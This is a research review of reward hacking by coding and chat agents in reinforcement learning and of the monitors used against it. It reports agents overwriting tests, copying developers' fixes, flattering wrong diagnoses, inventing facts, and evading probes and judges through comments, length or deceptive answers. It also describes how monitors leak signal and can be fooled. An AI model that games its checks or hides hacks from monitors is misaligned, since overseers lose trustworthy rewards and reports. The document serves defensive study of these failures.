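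A probe trained on the actual hack did better. Wong and colleagues built one from the outputs of three unmonitored runs. Before training, it was 93.5% accurate and caught 92% of hacks. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, none hacked and there was no drift. On seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift reached −0.32. These runs used an easier set of problems that overlapped with the ones used to build the probe, so the results probably overstate how well it works.

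Developers can rule out representation evasion by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which takes extra computation, but semantic evasion remains possible. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label the data that decided which chat answers earned a high reward. With reinforcement learning, some of the resulting models deceived in more than 85% of their answers, although the reported detector scores came from the original model's activations. The models became honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the KL penalty was strong enough.

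### Graded scores and rare verdicts

A monitor leaks a learning signal when differences in its output reveal which attempts it rates better. Suppose an agent makes four honest attempts at a problem and all four fail. The monitor gives each a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more suspicious. One developer subtracts three times the score from the reward, while another subtracts 3 points only if the score is above 0.5. The last two columns show each attempt's reward after the training algorithm compares it with the other three, as it normally does.

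| Attempt | Monitor's score | With a graded penalty | With a yes/no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −1.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | +1.34 | 0 |

The agent learns nothing from the yes/no penalty here, which is appropriate because no attempt hacked and none was correct. The graded penalty trains it to write more attempts like the fourth, whatever lowered that attempt's score. Scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would have the same effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

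Wong and colleagues compared graded penalties, yes/no penalties and screening, which skips flagged attempts as the Tencent team's masking did. They also varied the threshold at which the monitor flagged an attempt, and set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing the tests. To compare the results, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the other rewards.

A larger ratio was associated with fewer hacking runs (a correlation of −0.65) and with more drift in runs with probes (−0.24). The evidence that a strong signal suppresses hacking is therefore firmer than the evidence that it causes evasion. Part of the difference in strength may arise because the first correlation appears to be based on averages over many runs and the second on individual runs, which vary more. The judges' penalties varied too little for a similar analysis of evasion.

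Weak penalties failed because a hack could outscore an honest attempt even when caught. At half weight, a hack caught by a perfect monitor would still score 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success scores about 1.55 on average. Wong and colleagues found that agents under light or infrequent penalties hacked without first learning to evade the monitor.

The strongest signal, a graded probe penalty at double weight, caused a different failure. In 40% of runs, the agent stopped trying to solve problems and wrote answers that drew little penalty. In the run that the researchers examined closely, nearly all the flags had been false rejects. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that collapsed against probes, more than twice the usual amount.

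### What screening leaves in

Screening eliminated drift in runs with probes, since the only benefit of a lower score to the agent is that the attempt stays in the training data. Some of those agents still learned hacks that the probe missed. In runs with judges, screening worked no better than a penalty.

Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels marked an attempt as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Attempts that replaced the tests but had a correct solution stayed in the data and earned full reward, so replacing the tests became more common. Masking worked in the Tencent team's single run, probably because their execution checks tested for tampering whether or not the solution was correct. Labels used for screening need to cover the behaviour that leads to hacks as well as the hacks themselves.

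### Easier problems

The agent initially succeeded in about 20% of its attempts on the standard training set. Wong and colleagues built two easier sets of the same size, on which it started at 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, the agent hacked in six of ten runs on the easiest set and in all ten on the standard set. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking started about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of the runs on that set made almost no difference to how many involved hacking, so the easier problems did more than delay it.

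The inequality above suggests why. At a 20% success rate, a monitor needs a margin of 0.80 for honest work to earn more reward than hacking, and at 49% it needs 0.51. The Qwen3 235B judge meets only the second requirement. These success rates are averages, though. On the hardest problems, where the agent never succeeds honestly, s is zero, and a penalty equal to the test reward can at best reduce the reward for hacking to the reward for failing.

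A separate experiment with almost the same coding set-up partly supports this. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that easier problems prevented successful hacking in Phi-4-mini but not in Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them. They then limited how many correct attempts could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began hacking. Because this changed how much reward the models could get for honest solutions without changing the problems, it is stronger evidence than a comparison of easy and hard problems that scarce reward drives hacking.

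### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied their lessons to two tasks outside coding. They lowered the monitor's threshold so it flagged more, replaced hard examples with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or screened with the probe.

In the medical task, the model answered patients' questions, and patients often suggested a diagnosis. An answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. The hack was to agree with the wrong diagnosis. The original probe did not reduce hacking, and the original judge reduced it somewhat. After the changes, the probe reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored runs, and the judge reduced it by 23.2 points. Both resulting rates match that of a model trained without the loophole.

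The improved probe flagged 75% of hacks on the test set but also 48% of other answers. That many false rejects would probably have been very damaging if the probe had been used as a penalty. With screening, they mainly reduced the amount of training data, and the model's medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

In the biography task, the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them. The original judge had no effect on this behavior, while the improved one suppressed it completely, an 86.2-point reduction. The model's score for factual correctness still rose only from 0.23 before training to 0.32, while a model trained with a properly weighted reward scored 0.49.

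The probe mostly failed in this task. It caught 68% of false claims on its test data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, and the improved version reduced hacking by only 9 points. Easier examples and screening made the result slightly worse. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes for false claims as the reward itself, to train a model to hallucinate less.

An earlier conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that the redesigned monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to zero. The full paper reports only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, which is consistent with the biography probe's poor result.

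### Which lessons apply to patch assessors

The effect of graded scores should carry over to patch assessors, because it comes from how the training algorithm compares attempts, not from the kind of hack. A developer who trains on a learned verifier's continuous score leaks more signal to the agent than one who uses its yes/no verdict. The reasons for testing an assessor on patches from an agent trained against it, and for repeating that test with several seeds, should also carry over.

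The inequality applies less directly to overfitting patches because it assumes that a hack always passes. That is nearly true of replacing the tests, but an overfitting patch has to satisfy real tests. In the sparse-test experiments, such patches did not become much more common with training. An assessor with a margin below 0.65 might be adequate for them, but nobody has measured the margin it would need.

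The choice of hack matters most for the probes and for screening. Three runs supplied enough examples to train an accurate probe because replacing the tests is a single recognizable act, whereas overfitting patches have no such common feature. The researchers also set the judges' thresholds using examples of the hack, which a developer would not have before the hack appeared. For this hack, it would be simpler to deny the agent access to the tests, as Wu and Tang note of their own set-up.

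A deception probe may be especially unsuited to catching overfitting patches. An agent can write such a patch because it misunderstood the bug, and then there is no deception to detect.

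## Surface features that change the verdicts of code judges and classifiers

One of the Tencent team's agents got more hacks past a judge by describing them differently, and the hacks still worked. Other researchers have studied this weakness without training anything. They take code known to be correct or incorrect, change only how it looks, and run the assessor again.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

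A behaviour-preserving rewrite changes a program's text without changing its output on any input. The simplest example is renaming a variable, shown here on the overfitting patch from the first section.

```python
# Patch B
    return [int(n) for n in numbers if int(n) > 0]

# Patch B with a new variable name
    return [int(value) for value in numbers if int(value) > 0]
```

Both versions turn 2.7 into 2, so both are wrong, and a correctness assessor should give them the same verdict. If it accepts one and rejects the other, one verdict must be wrong. Researchers can therefore find some of an assessor's errors without knowing whether a patch is correct. This method misses consistent errors, such as those of an assessor that accepts every patch.

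### Comments, names and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*) tested language-model judges on solutions to beginners' programming contests. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution written by people, and removed all comments from the code. Six models then judged the programs, given only the code and the problem description, before and after six kinds of superficial change.

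Four of the changes add comments that claim the code is correct, suggest an expert wrote it, suggest a beginner wrote it, or misdescribe the task. Another replaces variable names with random letters, and the last adds functions that the program never calls. The table gives GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs. The margin is the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts.

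| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| Claim of correctness | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 |
| Hint of an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 45.4 |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 44.9 |
| Hint of a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 |
| Misdescribed task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 |

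All six judges were sensitive to some of the changes, and the average shift was similar in all five languages, at 7.4 to 8.0 points. The claim of correctness had the largest upward effect, raising LLaMA-3.1-70B's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 16.5% to 41.9%. Hints of an expert author had little effect, and adding one unused function shifted verdicts in no consistent direction. Misdescribing the task made judges stricter in nearly every case, by 15.3 points on average, though a comment that contradicts the code is a reasonable cause for suspicion. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The misdescription moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1.

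GPT-4o's margin stayed between 43 and 51 points throughout. The changes mainly made the model more lenient or stricter with every program, and had much less effect on how well it told correct programs from wrong ones. If all of an agent's patches carried the same comment, a developer could largely correct for the comment's effect by moving the threshold.

Best-of-n selection and training, however, compare patches with one another, and only some of those patches have the feature the judge favours. LLaMA-3.1-70B accepted 48.0% of wrong JavaScript programs that claimed to be correct and 48.5% of correct programs that made no such claim, so its verdict was almost useless for choosing between the two groups.

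The same figures suggest how strong the incentive to add the claim could be in training. Suppose an agent writes correct programs 40% of the time, and GPT-4o treats its programs like the Python programs in the table. GPT-4o would accept 56% of all the agent's programs without the claim and 66% with it. To reach 66% without the claim, the agent would have to write correct programs 61% of the time. With LLaMA-3.1-70B as the judge, no improvement in correctness could raise acceptance as much as adding the claim. It would accept 58% of this agent's programs with the claim, but only 49% without it even if every program were correct.

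Moon and colleagues examined length more closely with another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they added enough unused code to make the Python programs more than five times as long, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 36.5% to 53.4% for wrong programs and from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct ones. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

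They also tried to remedy this by having Gemini write test cases before giving a verdict. The average shift on wrong programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1, and on correct programs from 5.2 to 4.2. But accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%, because the judge rejected many more correct ones.

These were short contest programs, and the judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates for current models on repository patches could be quite different. The wrong programs had also failed the contest's tests, and patches that pass every available test are probably harder to judge. In the next experiment, the largest shifts were on hard cases.

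### Notes attached to a repair

A judge's verdict can also change when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked a judge to choose the better repair in each of 2,409 pairs from an existing benchmark, where one repair passed the tests and the other failed. In most conditions, the prompt also contained a short note describing the two repairs, for example that the first was a refined version of the second. They attached the same notes whichever repair was correct, so the notes gave no information about which repair was correct.

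The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialized in code. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What the note said of the first repair | Accuracy when the first repair was correct | Accuracy when the second was correct | How often the judge chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.4% | 49.3% | 59% |
| Follows expert guidance | 82.8% | 26.5% | 78% |
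| Refined version | 87.7% | 20.0% | 84% |
| Confident tone | 93.0% | 12.7% | 90% |
| Long and detailed | 51.2% | 61.7% | 45% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first repair nine times out of ten, largely regardless of the code. A developer who tested only pairs with the correct repair first would have measured 93% accuracy and concluded that the note helped.

That makes the study's results with a larger GPT model hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues tested it only in that order to save money. Calling the first repair "refined" raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 92.5%, but this could be because it favoured the first repair more, judged more carefully, or both. Almost all of the rise came from the harder pairs. Accuracy went from 65.8% to 84.4% on pairs the benchmark rates hard, and barely moved from 97% on easy ones. A third judge, Qwen3-4B, showed smaller shifts,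 but it gave a usable verdict on only about 42% of the repair pairs, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest.

Repeating the judgement would not have exposed the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict on a second run 65.8% of the time without a note and 87.1% of the time with the note about tone, even though the note lowered its accuracy, averaged over both orders of the repairs, from 58% to 53%. Swapping the order of the repairs is a better check, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it.

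The direction of an effect can differ between set-ups. Longer programs did better with Moon and colleagues' judge, but here a note describing a repair as long and detailed counted against it. Developers therefore have to measure the sensitivities of the particular judge and prompt they use.

The researchers wrote the notes in this experiment, but coding agents often write summaries of their own changes. A developer who passes such a summary to the judge lets the agent write a similar note.

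### Classifiers that look for vulnerabilities

Learned classifiers have similar weaknesses, according to research on the related task of vulnerability detection, in which a classifier decides whether a function contains a security flaw. Missing a flaw is equivalent to a patch assessor accepting an incorrect patch.

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 18 models and tested some of the better ones on altered code. It scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed functions caught and the share of sound functions passed. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors had trouble even with changes in formatting. PDBERT, one of the two best, lost about 6.9% when the researchers removed line breaks that it had seen in training.

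Li and colleagues applied four kinds of rewrite to the conditions and loops in 23,144 functions, producing 48,182 new versions with the same behaviour. The detectors' scores fell by an average of 1.3% under the mildest kind and 15.8% under the most damaging. Five of the smaller detectors scored 72% to 78% on the original functions, so the most damaging kind would remove around half of their advantage over guessing, or more. One of those five, UniXCoder, lost only 0.1% on average. Li and colleagues attribute this to its earlier training, which taught it to treat differently written versions of the same code alike.

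Replacing all names and text strings with neutral labels lowered the detectors' balanced accuracy by only 1% on average. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws, and these two larger changes nearly cancelled out.

These averages can badly understate what a deliberate search would find. Suppose a rewrite makes a detector miss 8 of 100 flaws it used to catch, and catch 7 it used to miss. The net loss is one flaw, but an attacker would use the rewrite only on the 8 where it works. With ten different rewrites, each with an independent 8% chance of hiding a given flaw, the attacker would hide 57% of the flaws the detector had caught. In a 2026 study of deliberate attacks, otherwise accurate detectors missed most of the flaws they had first caught, though one model did better.

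### Features that training finds by itself

Reinforcement learning can produce patches that fool the assessor even when no attacker intends it, because training makes any feature that raises the reward more common, whether or not anyone knew about that feature.

The clearest example in coding is in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), where Alibaba's Qwen team compares several kinds of reward for coding agents, including a monitor for repair tasks. For web pages, the team first built static judges, in which a language model received source code, fixed screenshots and a checklist averaging about 26 items per page.

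Before training, these judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human evaluators did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. (The count may include ties, which would lower the agreement rate.) Errors on single pages can cancel out in the ranking, which averages over hundreds of pages, but they do not cancel out in reinforcement learning, which compares individual attempts.

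When the team trained agents on the static judges, the agents wrote longer and longer styling code and scripts, and the scores rose with the length. The team also built an interactive judge, in which one model plans a series of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out in a real browser. A judge model then scores screenshots of the results against the checklist. Agents trained on this judge kept their code at a stable length and scored higher on the team's test tasks.

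A second example comes from agents that do errands in simulated phone apps instead of writing patches. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose verifier compares an agent's actions with a solution prepared by a person. The verifier requires exact matches for items such as identification numbers and uses a language-model judge for free text such as the body of a message. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language-model judge used alone.

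An agent trained against a language-model judge in this project apparently began producing complex strings that caused false accepts, until the researchers added a style check. The published verifier includes checks against hacking.

### From a sensitive judge to a drifting agent

A judge's sensitivity on fixed code, its failures under deliberate search and an agent's drift during training are different measurements, and a large effect in one does not guarantee a large effect in another. For example, training can only reinforce what the agent already produces at least occasionally, so it would not reinforce an attacker's rewrite that no agent would write by accident.

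Suppose a comment raises a wrong patch's average score by 0.12, about as much as the claim of correctness did with GPT-4o. Under the formula for the ideal trained policy with b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that comment by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If 10% of the agent's wrong patches had the comment before training, 27% would have it afterwards, but if one in a million had it, only about three in a million would. Moon and colleagues' random variable names are therefore probably more useful to an attacker than to an agent in training. Training is much more likely to exploit length, since it varies between ordinary attempts and can help on any task.

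The separate experiments come closest to agreeing on length. Gemini accepted wrong programs more often when they were longer, and the Qwen team's agents wrote longer code when static judges rewarded them. But the experiments used different judges and tasks, and a web page's code can be better for being longer. None of the studies discussed here measured a judge's sensitivity to a feature and then trained an agent against that same judge to see whether the feature became more common.

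Even if a feature spreads, it may not be the reason the judge fails, as with the explanations in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A more convincing test is to remove the feature from the trained agent's patches and rerun the judge. The Tencent team ran this test on comments and documentation, and their result remains the most direct evidence that a trained agent's text can cause false accepts.

### Judging behaviour instead of text

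One way to address this is to judge a patch by what it does and ignore how it reads. This works for an assessor that sees only a program's outputs, because a rewrite that preserves behaviour gives it the same evidence and so cannot change the verdict. The Qwen team offers this explanation for the interactive judge's resistance to longer code.

The interactive judge still received the source code and was shown the page in many more states than the static judges were, so the team's result does not establish that removing the text helped. Evidence of behaviour may have outweighed the influence of the text, in which case a longer run or a stronger agent might still find a way to exploit it. Stable length also rules out only one kind of exploitation. For instance, a judge that scores images could reward a page's polished appearance without detecting its hidden faults.

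Gaia2's verifier judged the agent's actions and ignored its reasoning, but the agent could still exploit it. The actions contained text, and a language model had to decide whether that text was acceptable. Much of what software does is produce text or images, so judging behaviour often means giving the output to another model, which has its own sensitivities to surface features.

Running a patch protects the assessor against misleading presentation, but it can still miss overfitting. As with the Tencent team's sparse tests, a run reveals the bug only if the assessor tries an input that exposes it and has the correct output to compare against.

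Developers who have to rely on reading code can first remove some of the agent's influence. Deleting comments would eliminate four of the six changes that Moon and colleagues tested, and replacing names with neutral labels would eliminate a fifth. Li and colleagues' results suggest that neutral names reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for vulnerability detectors. Given their formatting results, a classifier should also be trained on code prepared in the same way. Neither step deals with padding or restructured logic. Deleting comments may also cause more false rejects, because comments sometimes explain a legitimate choice.

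## Assessors revised while the agent trains

Most of the assessors discussed so far stayed fixed while the agent trained. An agent that finds a weakness in a fixed assessor can keep exploiting it for reward for the rest of the run. Lu and colleagues avoided this by repairing the tests soon after an agent exploited them. Developers can also update a monitor or a learned verifier during training, but each update can introduce new errors and makes it harder to tell whether the agent has improved or the assessor has changed.

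### Qwen's behaviour monitor

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained a coding model, Qwen-Turbo, on repair tasks built from real GitHub pull requests. The reward came from each task's tests, which check the finished code but not how the agent produced it, so an agent could pass them by finding the developers' fix online and copying it.

The team had removed later commits from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. They then used an automated review to check the agent's records for seven kinds of risky behaviour. Across all attempts, 60.0% passed the tests. The pass rate was 72.3% among the 4.3% of attempts that retrieved an existing solution, but only 47.3% among those that altered the tests and 41.5% among those that interfered with the test machinery.

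The team takes the low pass rates as a sign that its precautions made tampering less rewarding. The rates could also be low because an agent is more likely to tamper when it is already failing. If those attempts would have passed 20% of the time without tampering, then tampering still raised the agent's chance of passing.

The monitor targets behaviour that such precautions cannot prevent. It works in a loop:

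1. The system logs each attempt's commands, network accesses, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. It compares the log with a list of high-risk patterns, such as opening the original pull request. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the risk and the response.
3. If an attempt matches a pattern, a penalty reduces its reward.
4. After each training interval, the team samples attempts from the current agent, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
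5. A reviewing agent reads them and looks for new shortcuts.
6. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the list and uses the updated monitor in the next round.

The reviewer can find shortcuts the monitor misses because the sample includes attempts that passed without triggering the monitor. Suppose the reviewer reads 200 passing attempts, 1% of which use a new shortcut, and recognizes the shortcut in half the attempts that use it. It has about a 26% chance of finding at least two cases, the fewest that could count as recurring. If the shortcut spreads to 5% of attempts, the chance rises to 96%. A rare shortcut can earn rewards for a while, but the loop should catch it as it spreads. A shortcut the reviewer cannot recognize keeps its full reward however common it becomes.

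### What counts as a clean success

The team compared agents trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. A clean success passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a hacked success passes but triggers it. The last column is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Training | Clean successes | Hacked successes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No monitor | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
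| SWE-bench Verified | Monitor | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No monitor | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Monitor | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No monitor | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Monitor | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
| Average | No monitor | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Average | Monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

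On average, the monitored agent's test pass rate was 7.7 points lower than the unmonitored agent's, so a leaderboard based on tests alone would rank it lower. But its clean success rate was 20.3 points higher, partly because the unmonitored agent's clean successes fell sharply late in training.

The same monitor determined both the training penalty and which successes counted as "clean", so an undetected hack counts as a clean success. An agent can raise its clean rate by repairing more bugs, by switching to shortcuts the monitor misses, or by no longer looking up fixes for bugs it could have repaired anyway. The last change improves its conduct but not its ability to repair bugs.

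Undetected shortcuts could explain the whole gain only if about a third of the monitored agent's successes counted as clean were hacks. That seems like a lot for a regularly reviewed monitor to miss, although the judge that read the agent's reasoning in the Tencent experiment ended up missing nearly every hack. The true gain could also be larger than measured. The reviewer looked for new patterns in the monitored agent's attempts, so the monitor may have missed shortcuts that only the unmonitored agent used.

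The monitor may also flag legitimate work. In one of the team's examples of altering the tests, the agent added a new test file, which the team acknowledges may have been meant to reproduce the bug. If the monitor's patterns are this broad, some of the unmonitored agent's "hacked" successes were legitimate, and the penalty discouraged a useful way of working. The team does not report the monitor's false accept or false reject rates with these results.

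A patch that counts as clean may still be incorrect. In the earlier review, 30% of attempts showed signs of fitting the code to visible tests, more than showed any other risky behaviour. But the monitor's patterns, as the team describes them, mainly concern access to the developers' fix, so an overfitting patch that the agent wrote itself would probably count as clean.

An independent check would run both agents again with protected tests, no network access and no later commits in the repository, to block the known shortcuts. The Qwen team disabled network access when it tested agents that write whole projects. People, or a model not used in the monitor, would then read the passing attempts without knowing which agent produced them. Finally, tests not used in training would check the patches for overfitting. If the monitored agent kept a lead of about 20 points, the gain would be real.

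*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) ran a version of this check on a simpler task, in which small models learned to explain the decisions of access-control rules while training against deliberately weakened verifiers. An exact verifier also scored every attempt without affecting the reward, so the researchers could measure at each step how far the reward had moved from the correct score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes rescoring attempts with several verifiers that the policy never trained on.

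### Whether every fixed reward fails

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable, so verifiers must improve alongside them, a process the team calls co-evolution. One fixed reward did fail in their experiments, where the unmonitored agent increasingly passed the tests by taking shortcuts. The static judges they used for web pages also failed.

The monitor experiment doesn't test the claim directly, because it didn't include an agent trained with the original pattern list throughout. A monitor that was never updated might have done just as well. The results support using a monitor but don't show how much the updates contributed.

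The team also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a perfect general verifier, whether or not developers keep updating it. The theorem doesn't show whether a verifier's errors become more common during training.

Some fixed assessors did hold up. The code-only judge in the Tencent experiment suppressed hacking for all 160 steps, and in two of Zhang's three model families the share of false accepts stayed flat for 400 steps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model of training with a fixed, imperfect verifier, that wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones only if a certain condition holds. These results don't refute the Qwen team's claim, because it concerns agents that keep getting stronger and the experiments used small models in short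 runs.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and updated assessors more directly, in mathematics. It trained a policy on the scores of a reward model that compares each answer with a known correct one, and updated the reward model throughout training. For each update, a rule-based checker identified a correct answer from the policy, and another language model rewrote it to be wrong. The reward model then learned to score the correct version above the wrong one.

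The policy's accuracy fell from about 58% to below 52% at around step 120 with a fixed reward model, but reached 58.05% with one updated during training. The updates seem to have done more to prevent a collapse than to raise the best accuracy. They also added information from the rule-based checker, so the benefit may not have come entirely from keeping the reward model up to date with the policy.

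That checker was a dependable source of correct examples. In a separate test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, though it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. Repair agents rarely have anything as reliable, because a patch that passes the tests may still be wrong.

### A critic trained beside the coder

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) uses test results to keep a learned verifier, the critic, accurate during training. The critic and the coder are two sets of weights added to the same model. The coder makes eight attempts at each problem, and the system tests them all. The critic writes a short comment on each attempt and estimates the probability that it passes. It then learns from the test results to predict passes, score passing programs above failing ones, and name the type of failure.

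The critic's scores affect the coder only to the extent that they agree with the tests on the same group of attempts. The training signal for each attempt is

A + 0.5 · ρ · S

Here A is the attempt's test result and S is the critic's score, each measured against the group's average and spread as in SWE-RM's training. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between test results and critic scores within the group. It is positive when passing attempts tend to score higher and negative when failing attempts do.

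This invented group has four attempts and a ρ of 0.45.

| Attempt | Tests | Critic's score | Signal from tests alone | Signal with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.33 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.3 | +1.00 | +0.84 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.6 | −1.00 | −0.92 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.24 |

The critic changes how strongly the coder learns from each attempt, but with Cao and He's settings it cannot lift a failing attempt above a passing one in the same group. The tests put the two at least 2 points apart. With eight attempts, the critic can narrow that gap by at most 2|ρ| points, and |ρ| is below 1 whenever the critic is working against the tests.

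If all eight attempts fail, the test results do not vary, so ρ is undefined. Setting ρ to zero, the natural choice, would give the critic no influence on these hard bugs. SWE-RM's combined reward, by contrast, favours the failing patch that the verifier scores highest.

Cao and He removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, first as an average over six programming benchmarks and then on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository issues.

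| Version | Programming benchmarks | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.3% | 18.3% |
| One round of attempts at test time | 46.9% | 16.8% |
| Critic does not learn to name failures | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| Critic does not learn to separate passes from failures | 46.3% | 16.1% |
| Critic trained first, then the coder | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| Critic always trusted (ρ = 1) | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Critic has no effect on the coder's training | 45.2% | 15.0% |
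| Ordinary training on tests | 44.9% | 14.6% |

Using the critic in training added 3.1 points on the programming benchmarks, but only 0.8 when the system always relied on its scores. Most of the benefit therefore depended on checking the critic against the tests. Training the critic before the coder, the closest these experiments come to a fixed assessor, lowered performance by 2.1 points. On SWE-bench Lite, the drop was 2.4 points, or about seven issues.

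Over three seeds, the full system scored 3.7 points higher on SWE-bench Lite than ordinary training did, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.5, so this main comparison is fairly solid. However, the gain does not come entirely from a better coder, because the system also uses the critic at test time to choose which programs to run and to guide further attempts.

Training also seems to have made the critic more accurate. Its calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.213 for an untrained critic, and its AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.604. Cao and He also report a rank correlation of 0.71 between its scores and the test results. That is hard to reconcile with the AUC, which would limit the correlation to about 0.4 if both figures described the same pass/fail data. Cao and He may have calculated the two figures differently.

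Cao and He report seeing no reward hacking, but they give no measurement of it. The critic learns what is correct from the tests, so it learns to score overfitting patches highly, as SWE-RM does. Two of the benchmarks use strengthened tests, and the system gained 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 3.4 on MBPP+. This is some evidence that the coder was not just learning to satisfy weak tests.

Better tests would address this weakness, and some systems train a model to write them as the coder improves. *Code-A1* (2026) trains the coder and the test writer as separate models with opposing goals, so that one model cannot collude with itself. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains a single model for both jobs. The model first learns to write tests that a reference solution passes, then tests that catch wrong programs. Its code is scored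 only on the dataset's own tests, which prevents faulty new tests from distorting the coding reward but also prevents good ones from correcting it.

### A stronger model finds more wrong patches

If the Qwen team is right, a stronger model should find more ways to exploit the same tests. Shreshth Rajan measured this in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He asked a language model to write patches that would pass each task's tests without solving the issue. The model also saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the solution it must not return.

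Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on further inputs. The table shows the share of tasks where a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Model writing the patches | Any difference | Difference on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
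| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

With the same prompt and tests, the stronger model found a patch with different behaviour for more than twice as many tasks. The measured rate of false accepts therefore depends on both the tests and the model searching for their weaknesses. This fits the Qwen team's claim, although some of these patches may be acceptable alternatives. The tasks also came from only two projects, and nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches.

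Without the reference fix, Sonnet 5.5 often solved the issue by accident, and 28 of its 91 passing patches matched that fix. An auditor who counted all 91 as hacks would have blamed the tests for accepting correct code.

An agent in training does not see the reference fix and has no instruction to avoid solving the issue, so the 57.8% rate is weak evidence of how often it would write a wrong patch. Rajan also examined agents' attempts that other researchers had used as training data because they passed the tests. He compared 873 patches for SWE-smith tasks with the reference fixes and found that 19.4% behaved differently on a case in the issue. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and the equivalent figure for R2E-Gym was 5.4%. These rates are much lower than those from deliberate search, but the tasks were different.

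### Checking the revisions

When an audit finds a wrong patch that passes, the obvious response is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 rejected it, usually because the test had a mistake. If a system added five tests like these to a task without checking them, and their faults were independent, the reference fix would have less than a 1% chance of still passing, and training would penalize the agent for writing it when it failed.

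Rajan also used a language-model judge to assess whether each new test accepted the reference fix and rejected the wrong patch. The judge returned 92 yes verdicts over four runs. Rajan could check 61 of them by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference fix, and in the other 16 it accepted both the fix and the wrong patch.

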